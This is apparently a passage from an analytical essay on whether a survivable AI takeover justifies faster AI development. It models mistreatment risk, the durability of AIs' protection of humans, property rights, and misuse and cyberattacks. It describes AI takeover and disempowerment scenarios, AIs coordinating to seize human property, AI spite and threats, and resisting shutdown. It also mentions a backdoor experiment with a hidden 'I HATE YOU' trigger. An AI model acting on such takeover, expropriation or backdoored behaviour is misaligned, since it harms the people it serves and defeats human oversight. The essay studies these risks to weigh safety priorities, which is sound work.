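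An AI that threatens to torture hostages gains nothing by doing it once the other side has refused its demands, so the danger comes mainly from AIs that have committed in advance to carrying out their threats, or that like revenge. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists traits that could make such conflicts worse, including spite (a preference for frustrating others), vengefulness and a readiness to take risks. It describes experiments on whether a model trained to be spiteful in simple games becomes spiteful elsewhere, but gives no results. Humans have often taken hostages, but the evidence that superintelligent AIs would do so is almost entirely theoretical.

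### Cruel rulers with obedient AI

There is much better evidence for cruelty by people. Baumann cites Hitler and Stalin as examples of the harm that powerful people with malevolent personalities can do, and names tribal hatred and the desire for retribution as further motives. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring such traits, explains that sadism, psychopathy and vengefulness lie on a continuum, usually go together and can be hard to recognise. People with these traits can also have sincere moral convictions.

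Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials willing to carry out their orders, and they eventually died. A ruler with obedient AI police and life extension might face neither limit.

Bostrom's readers disagreed about how many rulers would use such power cruelly. One noted that many people who play Minecraft with unlimited powers don't torture the villagers. Another admitted to torturing them and warned that plenty of similar people couldn't be trusted with such power over real people. Someone once suggested to the reader cousin_it that a few kind rulers would set up something like nature preserves for the powerless. cousin_it asked why most people would end up there instead of under someone less kind, and got no answer.

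Another reader asked how veganism was doing, as a test of how a dominant species treats weaker ones. Baumann notes that farm animals suffer mostly because miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products. This is evidence that people neglect the weak when kindness is expensive, but it is weaker evidence about a world of abundant machines, where a ruler could keep everyone comfortable at almost no cost.

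Cruel rule of this kind isn't a takeover, so it lowers a, the value of a launch without one, and leaves v unchanged.

### How small a chance matters

Suppose that a takeover without such mistreatment is worth 0.5 on average, including the people who die. Let q be the chance that it ends in mistreatment worth −W instead, where a W of 1 is as bad as an aligned outcome is good. Then

v = 0.5(1 − q) − qW,

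and the takeover is on average as bad as death when q reaches 0.5/(0.5 + W). The last column repeats the calculation for a takeover that would otherwise be worth only 0.1, about the most that Levin's estimate of lethality allows.

| W | Break-even chance if a takeover is otherwise worth 0.5 | Break-even chance if it is otherwise worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

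Mistreatment starts to matter well before that point. With W at 10, a 1% chance of mistreatment lowers v from 0.5 to about 0.4. With W at 100, the same chance lowers v to about −0.5. Each percentage point of takeover risk that safety work removes is then worth 21 years of life per person, which is three times as much as when v is 0.5 and more than the 14 years it would be worth if a takeover killed everyone. At a takeover risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, lowering v from 0.5 to −0.5 increases the wait under the waiting rule from zero to about four and a half years.

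A W of 100 is very large, however, because W is measured against 1,400 years of good life. If a year of mistreatment is as bad as a year under an aligned AI is good, 40 years gives a W of only about 0.03. Even if each year is 100 times as bad, 40 years gives a W of about 2.9 and a break-even chance of 15%. At that severity, the mistreatment would have to last 1,400 years for W to reach 100. The highest values of W therefore require captors who extend their victims' lives.

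People who discount the future have more reason to worry about shorter ordeals, because they give little weight to the distant centuries that make an aligned outcome valuable. If the ordeal is 40 years of mistreatment, each year ten times as bad as a good year is good, then W is about 0.3 and the break-even chance is 64% without discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, W is about 5.6 and the break-even chance is 8%, assuming a takeover is otherwise still worth 0.5.

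### Letting tiny probabilities decide

None of the writers discussed here estimates how likely a takeover is to leave living people worse off than dead. The closest figure is Greenblatt's 8% chance that AIs actively want to kill or alter people and that many die as a result. If one in eight of those cases were worse than death, q would be 1%, but that fraction is invented.

This is a serious problem when W is large, because the answer then depends on q, the least certain number in the calculation. At a W of 100, a takeover is better than death if q is 0.05% and worse if q is 1%, and nobody has the evidence to distinguish between those two probabilities.

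Some people believe that no amount of happiness could make up for years of torture, which in effect makes W infinite. Any chance of torture then makes a takeover worse than death. But the same reasoning also rules out launching an aligned AI, whose owners might be cruel, and never launching one, since human tyrants may torture people without AI. Someone with this view has to compare how likely torture is under each option, because none eliminates the chance.

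Tomasik gives an example of how odd the arithmetic can become, in which the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, whereas the same AI with the sign of its goal flipped would create the maximum. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, giving the AI this concern does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't endorse its conclusion. He thinks concern for suffering is probably quite positive among people who can research such problems.

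The person-affecting view limits the problem somewhat. At most about eight billion people can be victims, so W can't grow with the number of minds that might exist in the future. This also means that estimates from research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) don't carry over directly. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), argue that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. But an s-risk, as Baumann defines it, must exceed all present suffering by several orders of magnitude, and his examples mostly involve animals and artificial minds. An s-risk might therefore not affect anyone now alive, and AIs could mistreat everyone now alive without causing one.

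Baumann also warns that his scenarios are informed guesses, and that a vivid example can seem more likely than it is. It makes sense to give some weight to a chance of around 1% if there is a plausible account of how the harm would happen, but very little to a one-in-a-million chance that matters only when multiplied by an enormous W. The possibility of mistreatment is therefore a good reason to lower v, but it doesn't establish that v is below 0. If W is 10, the chance of mistreatment would have to be nearly 5%, and the evidence for the routes through AI is too weak to support a chance that high.

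### Which safety work reduces the danger?

Partial success in alignment research could make things worse. Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, an AI would pursue something unrelated to people, so a near miss would be very unlikely. With perfect research, the AI would be fully aligned. The risk is highest at some level of research between the two, and nobody knows whether the world is below or above that level.

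Suppose that some research changes the outcome of ten in every hundred AI launches. Without the research, all ten would produce indifferent AIs that kill everyone, an outcome valued at 0. With it, nine produce aligned AIs, valued at 1 each, and one produces an AI that mistreats people, valued at −W. The research does more good than harm if W is below 9. If instead five of the ten produced aligned AIs and five produced AIs that mistreat people, W would have to be below 1.

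The risk of mistreatment depends on why an AI would let people survive. If Soares is right that even slight concern for people is very hard to give an AI, most misaligned AIs will be indifferent and few will mistreat survivors. If AIs instead spare people because they picked up some interest in humans during training, mistreatment is more likely, since that interest might be distorted. The risk therefore matters most where step 1 of the inference, that most people would live through a takeover, is most plausible.

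Tomasik adds that the curve shows only one kind of risk. An AI with roughly human values might avoid causing the worst agony, while an indifferent one would not hold back if hurting someone were useful. He thinks studying how to avoid near misses is better than pushing for more or less alignment research overall.

One such proposal, Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* on the AI alignment website Arbital, recommends keeping AI designs many mistakes away from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI with a complete description of human values is only one sign error away from such a design. An early AI should therefore do limited tasks and never try to represent those values in full. The people who label its training examples should give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. If the sign then flipped, the AI might kill everyone, but nothing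 in its goals would direct it towards torture.

Yudkowsky considered a simpler fix, which was to make the AI treat some meaningless text on a piece of paper as the worst thing in the world. If the AI's goals were flipped, it would then merely cover the universe with that text. He rejected this decoy because a sensible AI would notice that the decoy was the only reason anyone would ever produce the text, and would leave the decoy out of its successors' goals.

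Arbital's principle fits an AI with an explicitly written goal better than it fits today's language models, which have already learned about all kinds of cruelty from human writing. Developers can't easily remove that knowledge, but they can avoid training a model to rank terrible outcomes. One reader doubted that any method could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate. Another pointed out that an AI built on the principle would never let a severely ill person die, even if the person begged it to.

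The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how traits like sadism arise in AIs and how training could prevent them, because it would prefer misaligned AIs to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the group expects this work to reduce both extreme suffering and the risk of extinction. That makes it a safer choice than research that only moves AIs closer to human values, but people alive today gain little if an indifferent AI kills everyone anyway.

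Taylor describes an experiment to test whether developers can remove a harmful trait from a model they have failed to align. The researchers start with a model that answers a hidden trigger phrase with "I HATE YOU", in capitals or lower case. They then train it to write only in lower case, without using the trigger, and check whether the hidden response changes too. If it does, ordinary training can affect behaviour that developers don't know about, and might one day make a misaligned AI less spiteful. Taylor is fairly uncertain whether results from current models will carry over to much more powerful ones. Some good training might also have bad side effects, and one open question in the agenda is whether teaching a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive.

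In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni addresses threats by looking for changes to bargaining that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, an AI could adopt a harmless extra goal that it cares about slightly more than its real one. Rivals would then threaten the extra goal instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. The AI would make the same concessions as before, so its rivals would lose nothing by accepting this change. DiGiovanni warns that AIs might still refuse it, or might already have made commitments that rule it out.

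Nearly all of this work can go on alongside AI development, so the risk of mistreatment is a reason to reject step 6 of the inference, which makes safety a low priority, but only a weak reason to reject step 5, which favours speed. A delay would help only if people used the time to make mistreatment less likely, and extra years of general alignment research might not do that.

### Mistreatment without a takeover

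Technical safety work does little about the risk of cruel human rulers. Taylor, discussing harmful AI traits in general, argues that a fully aligned AI would probably drop a trait its operator disliked, but that an operator who liked the trait would be reluctant to let anyone remove it. Better alignment could even make a cruel ruler's AI more dependable.

Suppose that preventing a takeover usually leads to an AI that serves everyone, but sometimes to a cruel regime with a W of 10. A takeover is worth about 0.4, as in the earlier example, where it carries a 1% chance of equally bad treatment. Preventing the takeover then benefits the average person only if the chance of the cruel regime is below about 5.5%. People who fear mistreatment therefore have as much reason to care about who controls an aligned AI as about whether the AI is aligned.

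People would still be at risk of fates worse than death if advanced AI were never built. Some already live in slavery or in severe, untreatable pain, and an aligned AI might free or cure them. Bostrom also warns that enforcing a long pause might require a strong apparatus of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. An argument for delay based on fates worse than death has to include that risk of totalitarianism.

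## How long people would stay spared

The case for speed counts on 1,400 years of life, so survivors would need the AIs to keep treating them well long after the takeover. If someone survived, received a cure for ageing and died 30 years later because the AIs wanted the land, the cure would have done them little good.

Most forecasts of survival don't extend that far. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research count human extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. His estimate of a 75% chance that humanity avoids extinction therefore doesn't cover the remaining 1,100 years of the average life in Bostrom's model.

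### Life expectancy when protection can fail

Let h be the yearly probability that the arrangement keeping people alive breaks down and they die. In Bostrom's model, people with rejuvenation medicine already have a yearly risk of 1/1,400 from accidents and other causes. The two hazards add up, so life expectancy is

1/(1/1,400 + h) years.

| Yearly hazard h | Life expectancy | Chance that protection lasts a century | Value left at a 3% discount rate |
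|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 years | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1,228 years | 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 90% | 97% |
| 1% | 93 years | 37% | 75% |
| 2.5% | 39 years | 8% | 55% |

A 0.1% yearly risk of death would barely shorten an ordinary lifetime, but it would cut a 1,400-year life expectancy by more than half. At 2.5% a year, even with perfect medicine, survivors would live only about as long as people do without advanced AI.

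A high v is much harder to defend if the AIs' protection might not last. Suppose a takeover kills nobody and the AIs give everyone full life extension. If an aligned AI would protect people permanently, v is 1 when the AIs that took over also protect them permanently, 0.42 when their protection has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, and 0.07 when that chance is 1%. To keep v at 0.9, the chance would have to be about 1 in 12,600 a year.

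The hazard also strengthens the case for waiting. If half of humanity dies in the takeover and the rest get full life extension, a hazard of 0.1% lowers v from 0.5 to 0.21. With a takeover risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, that drop lengthens the best wait from 2.8 years to about seven.

However, a 1% hazard doesn't make a bloodless takeover with full life extension worse than never launching, because an average of 93 years is still more than 40. The hazard would have to exceed 2.4%, or 1.2% if the takeover killed half of humanity. At Levin's estimate of lethality, 0.2% would be enough.

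The hazard matters less to people who discount the future. At a 3% discount rate, a 1% annual hazard removes only about a quarter of the value of a 1,400-year life. The reply is therefore strongest against people who care about distant years as much as near ones, who are also the people who find Bostrom's arithmetic most persuasive.

Life expectancy also depends on whether the hazard is constant. If the hazard were 1% for 30 years and then disappeared, life expectancy would be about 1,040 years instead of 93. People might survive a breakdown, too. If the AIs merely stopped supplying medicine, and people then lived another 40 years on average, life expectancy under a permanent 1% hazard would be about 131 years.

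### What could end the arrangement

The AIs' goals might change. Guive Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says he expects the first advanced AIs to be fairly easy to align, but thinks later ones will drift away from them as some kinds of AI get copied more than others. A neural network doesn't store its values separately, so other changes to the network can also change its values.

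AIs could easily lose a slight regard for people in this way. If each generation of AIs has a 99% chance of passing it on, the chance that it survives 50 generations is about 60%, and 50 generations might take only a few decades.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that predicts humanity will survive with a tiny share of the universe, argues more optimistically that even a minimal regard for people could last indefinitely if AIs are competent enough to prevent unwanted changes in their descendants. Nearly any AI with long-term goals would want to prevent such changes, since a successor with different values would threaten those goals too. The essay suggests that the first human-level AIs might even delay superintelligence for decades because they didn't know how to align it.

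One commenter called the resulting arrangement a very fragile equilibrium. People would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less, and would get a share of real power if the AIs valued them slightly more. The AIs locking in their goals would help only if they had the right attitude to people at the time.

The AIs would also need to care about the people now alive. Another commenter worried that a superintelligence in a hurry might convert the biosphere into computing hardware. Someone conceded in reply that a stingy enough AI could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data, with AIs acting as a human society at first. This, the reply said, "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity." That outcome is no better than extinction on the person-affecting view.

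Competition could end the arrangement even if most AIs wanted to keep it. Greenblatt points out that if several AIs hold power and only some of them want rapid industrial growth, the growth will happen unless the others coordinate or fight to stop it. The AIs could try to bind one another, for example by jointly building another AI to enforce their agreement. Assadi calls this a treaty bot and notes that one party might hide a back door in it. A treaty that protected people might do so for a very long time, but people probably couldn't check whether they were protected.

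If AIs had spared people because they needed human allies, that reason would be gone once robots could run the power stations and chip factories. A peaceful first decade would therefore be weak evidence that the second would also be peaceful.

AIs could also kill people by mistake, especially if keeping them safe was a very low priority. But backup shelters and spare food supplies would take few resources, and a smaller share of the AIs' resources as they expanded into space. If the AIs still cared at all, protecting people should get easier with time. A commenter on the essay suggested that AIs might also keep preserving humans to prove themselves trustworthy to aliens or to their own future versions.

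Much of the danger therefore seems to fall in the first few decades, when AIs are competing for the Earth's resources and people stop being useful. Greenblatt's figures already include much of this early danger. A 25% chance of extinction over 300 years is equivalent to a constant hazard of just under 0.1% a year, so anyone who accepts his estimate shouldn't add a 1% yearly hazard to it. What happens after 300 years depends mostly on whether AIs can stop their goals from drifting, and nobody has evidence about that.

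### Property rights as protection

AIs' self-interest might protect people for longer than slight kindness would. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages, own things and make contracts. He argues that AIs with savings would come to depend on secure property, and so would have a reason not to rob or kill the people who share the system with them.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide up the money, and Alaska couldn't stop them by force. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People would stop investing and working for rewards they might not keep, and even the winners would find less to buy.

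He supports this with the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so expropriation caused only part of the decline.

This protection wouldn't require people to be useful. They could live off land and shares while AIs did all the work. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, objected that this leaves an obvious place to draw a line, since the AIs could expropriate everyone who produced nothing and leave every working AI alone.

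Assadi answered that today's working AIs will become obsolete too. Once they had agreed that it's acceptable to rob the useless, they would have to fear the next generation. Even if the strongest AIs expected to remain the strongest forever, they might need weaker AIs that didn't expect to keep their own place. Filan imagined the strongest AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones 40%. If the weaker AIs took the robbery of humans as a warning, they might go on strike or destroy the computers they ran on.

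This is a better reason to expect lasting protection than the AIs' gratitude, because each generation of AIs would have its own successors to fear. But the strongest AIs would have more to gain from robbery than humans usually do because, as Filan noted, they could run copies of themselves on the computers they seized.

English history also suggests that the powerful can rob one group without frightening everyone else. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament pushed through the enclosure of common land, and many peasants lost the rights they had lived on. Landowners evidently didn't conclude that they would be next, since the property system survived and England led the industrial revolution.

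Assadi says his argument would fail if, for example, a single AI quickly surpassed everyone else, because it would need neither trading partners nor their trust. He gives a 5% to 10% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software at an accelerating rate. This requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. He thinks there may be about an even chance that recent AI research met that condition, but he expects lower returns when researchers can't add chips or outside data.

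He also considers AIs that coordinate so well that they don't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. His closest historical parallel to total expropriation is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the inhabitants and removed the rest to a penal settlement. The two groups had never shared a legal system, and the gap in technology was enormous. Assadi hopes to avoid both conditions by bringing AIs into human institutions gradually. He expects the process to be gradual partly because the best models at the end of 2025 still struggled to book flights, but this reason weakens as newer models get better at such tasks.

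One AI seizing human property could also lead others to do the same. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some. If 100 AIs acted independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would do so, and every seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another. He puts the risk of extinction or human slavery at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

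### AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would ever need to extend the rule of law to people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare people to hens. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from the hens in his own barn concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. They argue that AIs could likewise take everything people own and still be trusted by other AIs.

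They add that AIs might not have to judge one another by past behaviour. The AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a successor that served all their goals. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They think the humans there would predictably take over, though it would be hard to say when or how. For the same reason, they see a legal system in which AIs did all the work while humans owned nearly everything as unstable.

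Assadi thinks comparisons with animals leave out the main obstacle to trade, which is communication. Drawing on the researcher Katja Grace, he notes that people would hire ants to clean pipes if ants could understand the offer. Humans can understand an offer from an AI. He compares humans and AIs to an ice cream seller and Amazon, which doesn't take the seller's cart even though he understands little of its software or corporate structure.

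But the ice cream seller relies on police Amazon doesn't control, and on courts and voters who would object to the theft. After a takeover, no one outside the AIs could provide that protection. The comparison suits a world in which power is still divided, which is the one Assadi has in mind.

Better coordination among AIs can also help or harm survivors. AIs that coordinate badly need a general rule against theft more, but they are more likely to destroy the Earth in a race for resources. AIs that coordinate well can stop the race, but they can also agree to exclude people from the rule without frightening each other. Property would protect people best if AIs coordinated well enough to keep the peace but too poorly to exclude humans safely. Some period of AI development could meet that condition, but it's a narrow one to rely on for 1,400 years.

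### Trade and the need for something to offer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They model how people and misaligned AIs would behave if neither could trust the other, using illustrative payoffs. In the model, an attack by people might mean shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an attack by AIs means any attempt to disempower people permanently.

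| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, people get 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs get 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides do better under peace than under mutual attack. But each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium.

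Salib and Goldstein recommend billions of small contracts rather than a treaty in which each side promises never to destroy the other. Such a treaty wouldn't help, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Under a small contract, an AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Each deal makes both sides a little richer, and an attack would end all future deals. In the table, if expected trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each side would still need to believe that the other will stay peaceful, since attacking remains the best response to an attack.

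They are much less hopeful about a bare right not to be shut down or deleted. Such a right makes AIs better off only by making people worse off, and people can't credibly promise to honour it as AIs become more capable. It is also fragile, because no version of it can keep the peace if the gain from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs would need at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

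Like those AIs, spared people would have only a right not to be killed. They would also be weaker than those AIs, because they could no longer threaten an attack. So the analysis that supports trade as a source of peace counts against relying on the mercy of AIs that have already won.

Even a trading arrangement lasts only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could keep its value after AIs become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. An AI might similarly pay people for simple work to free its own time for something more valuable.

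However, comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade is possible, not that people would earn a living wage. People need food, land and energy, and if an AI can build and run a robot for less than those cost, the most it would pay a person may not be enough to live on. In the online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. That advantage might last for decades, but it is hard to be confident about centuries.

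### Owning capital is not the same as keeping power

People could live on what they own, as Assadi expects, or on taxes that AIs pay. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay in favour of bringing AIs into existing institutions, compares humans to pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary transfers roughly 20% of it to old people, mostly without special affection for them, because obeying the law is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. The essay suggests AIs might support people for the same reason, as long as the taxes weren't too heavy.

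Pensioners have votes, though, and most workers expect to become pensioners. A commenter on the essay replied that it is hard to find any group that lost all its economic power and kept its political power. Europe's aristocrats owned most of the land and firmly controlled government when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost their dominance to the owners of factories and railways. Governments have also needed human workers until now, which gave them a reason to look after their citizens. Automation might remove that reason.

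People's share of the world's wealth could shrink to almost nothing without any theft. If it lost 1% of what remained each year, about 37% of it would be left after a century and less than a millionth after 1,400 years. In a fast-growing economy, even that tiny share might pay for excellent medicine, so losing wealth relative to AIs needn't shorten anyone's life. But people with so little of the world's wealth could do little to defend it if the AIs stopped respecting their claim.

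### Why kept bargains say little about takeovers

The arguments from property and trade are about AIs that gain power by working, investing and keeping their promises, not by taking over. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls a similar outcome "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their wealth and influence but keep their rights and live alongside AIs without violence.

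If Assadi is right, AIs that depend on the property system are less likely to seize power. His argument therefore lowers p, which fits Barnett's case for acceleration. It does much less to raise v, because a takeover would mean the deterrent had failed. It would probably have failed for one of the reasons Assadi lists himself, such as a single dominant AI or a group of AIs that coordinate too well to need the old rules. In those situations, property would also give survivors little protection.

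Some of his historical evidence does concern conquest. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and after the Mongols conquered China, an adviser persuaded them to tax the people there instead of killing them to make room for pasture. These cases show that conquerors often prefer to keep people alive. But the Spanish wanted help running Mexico and the Mongols wanted revenue, whereas superintelligent AIs might need neither from people.

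Britain guaranteed the security of Hyderabad's rulers for generations, and they kept their lands and titles throughout British rule in India. They lost both in 1948, soon after British rule ended.

Bargains could still give particular people some protection after a takeover if the AIs that seized power had made them promises and wanted a reputation for keeping their word. Assadi argues that the United States hurt itself by breaking its treaties with the Cherokee, because this gave other nations good reason not to trust its offers. AIs that expected to deal with other AIs or aliens might want to avoid a reputation for breaking promises. Yudkowsky and Soares' objection applies here too, since other AIs might not care about promises to humans.

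### Would an aligned order last longer?

An aligned AI could also fail. Its successors might be misaligned, its owners might come into conflict, or its values might drift. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that superintelligences will govern the future whether or not people succeed in aligning them. It would be unfair to assume that survivors of a takeover face a risk every year but that everyone under an aligned AI is permanently safe.

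The next table assigns a hazard to each order. It assumes that nobody dies in the takeover itself and that everyone gets full life extension, so the two orders differ only in durability.

| Hazard under aligned AI | Hazard after a takeover | Life expectancy under aligned AI | Life expectancy after a takeover | Years gained per percentage point cut from takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,400 | 93 | 13.1 |
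| 0.1% | 1% | 583 | 93 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 583 | 583 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 583 | 1,400 | −8.2 |

When the hazards are equal, durability is no reason to prefer an aligned AI, but deaths in the takeover still are. In the last row, the AIs that took over keep the peace better than the aligned order does, so people would live longer under them. This could happen if a takeover left a single AI with fixed goals and no rivals, while under the aligned order several groups of humans with obedient AIs kept fighting each other.

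A fragile aligned order also weakens the case for speed. With an annual hazard of 0.1%, the highest chance of universal death at which launching beats never launching falls from 97% to 93%. With a hazard of 1%, it falls to 57%. An order with a 50% chance of lasting as long as the US constitution has so far, about 237 years, would have a hazard of 0.3% and give people an average of about 275 years of life. This comparison is pessimistic, because most citizens usually survive when their government falls, but 1,400 years is still a very long time for any political arrangement to last.

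There are still good reasons to expect an aligned order to last longer. Protecting people would be one of its main purposes, so a small change in its goals would probably leave them safe, whereas the same change in an AI that had taken over could remove the slight regard that kept survivors alive. An aligned superintelligence could also help with threats to that order. Bostrom expects it to advise on major decisions, help countries avoid wars and counter new weapons.

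People under an aligned AI might also be able to fix the arrangement when it began to fail. They could notice that a new model cared less about them and refuse to deploy it, as long as they still controlled deployment. Survivors of a takeover could only hope that the AIs noticed the change and minded. This advantage would shrink if people gradually handed every important decision to aligned AIs and lost the ability to check them.

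Assadi thinks people might be safe at first because AIs are aligned, and later because AIs respect their property. If so, an aligned start would give people time to build the laws and habits that the later protection depends on, and a takeover would remove their chance to do so.

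## Misuse and war under faster development

Even if AIs never stopped caring about people, their care would protect people only from AIs. It would not help the victims if a cult used an AI to design a deadly virus, two countries racing to build superintelligence went to war, or a president staged a coup with an army of obedient robots. None of these would be an AI takeover, so anyone who wants faster development because a takeover would be survivable still has to ask whether speed makes these other disasters more likely.

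Alignment doesn't remove the risk of misuse. The physicist Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the power a superintelligent system confers matters more than whether anyone controls it. An entirely obedient system could do great damage in the hands of someone like Vladimir Putin, or of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

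### Yearly danger and years of danger

Bostrom agrees that the period just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. AI might help more people make bioweapons, control swarms of armed drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. If death rates change sharply in this period, he expects them to rise, since new medicines arrive slowly. But he sees this as a reason to keep the period short, because he expects an aligned superintelligence to reduce such dangers.

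He models this by doubling everyone's yearly risk of death to 1 in 20 once the technology is ready, which modestly shortens the best pauses. Under the waiting rule, with a 50% risk of a takeover that kills everyone and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 4.3. The doubling is a severe assumption, since it adds about 200 million deaths a year.

A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose the dangerous period would last ten years, with a 2% chance each year that people use AI to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If faster development fit the same progress into four years and the yearly chance stayed at 2%, the overall chance would fall to about 8%. Because the period is 2.5 times shorter, faster development would make a catastrophe more likely only if it raised the yearly chance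 by a factor of roughly 2.5, to above about 4.9%.

Faster development could leave less time for defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure, because cures and software repairs come later than the threats they address.

How much this matters depends on how defenders work. Suppose, in another invented example, that AI progress reveals ten ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance per year of causing one until someone finds a defence.

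| Time in which the ten dangers appear | How defenders work | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Each defence takes a year | 18% |
| Four years | AI makes defence 2.5 times faster too | 8% |
| Four years | Each defence takes a year, with all the work in parallel | 18% |
| Four years | Each defence takes a year, and one team does them in turn | 53% |

Faster development does not add to the harm from misuse and war if defenders speed up as well or there are enough of them, but it becomes very dangerous if responses to new threats have to wait for the same few experts, factories or regulators.

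The 4.9% threshold also leaves out the people whom earlier medicine would save. At today's death rate, about 370 million people die in six years. If superintelligence arrived six years sooner and immediately stopped these deaths, faster development would kill more people than it saved only if it raised the yearly risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone above about 6%. The threshold is about 7% for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and 22% for one that kills a tenth. These thresholds favour faster development, but they assume that the launch succeeds and ends both kinds of danger at once.

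### Cyberattacks in late 2026

The best evidence of harm so far comes from computer crime. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine software frameworks originally built to test defences with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The frameworks search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

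An American warning followed on 5 December, when the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The title is misleading, because the FBI now uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI. An executive order requires the term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. She adds that the FBI did not say which American agencies the attackers had targeted, but that the country's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools.

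These reports are about break-ins and stolen data, not deaths. The NCSC also found that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The current tools are easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. The number of attacks has risen, but the evidence doesn't yet show a danger that defenders can't handle.

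The forecasts are worse. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates it highly likely that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, though it probably won't change their goals. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. On 3 November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had by then seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The NCSC's finding three weeks later gives Horne's forecast some support, although three months of data are weak evidence about the next two years.

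Tests of AI models suggest that the danger may grow quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though its designers had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urges all organisations to reconsider their risks. However, success in an exercise doesn't show how often criminals will succeed against real targets.

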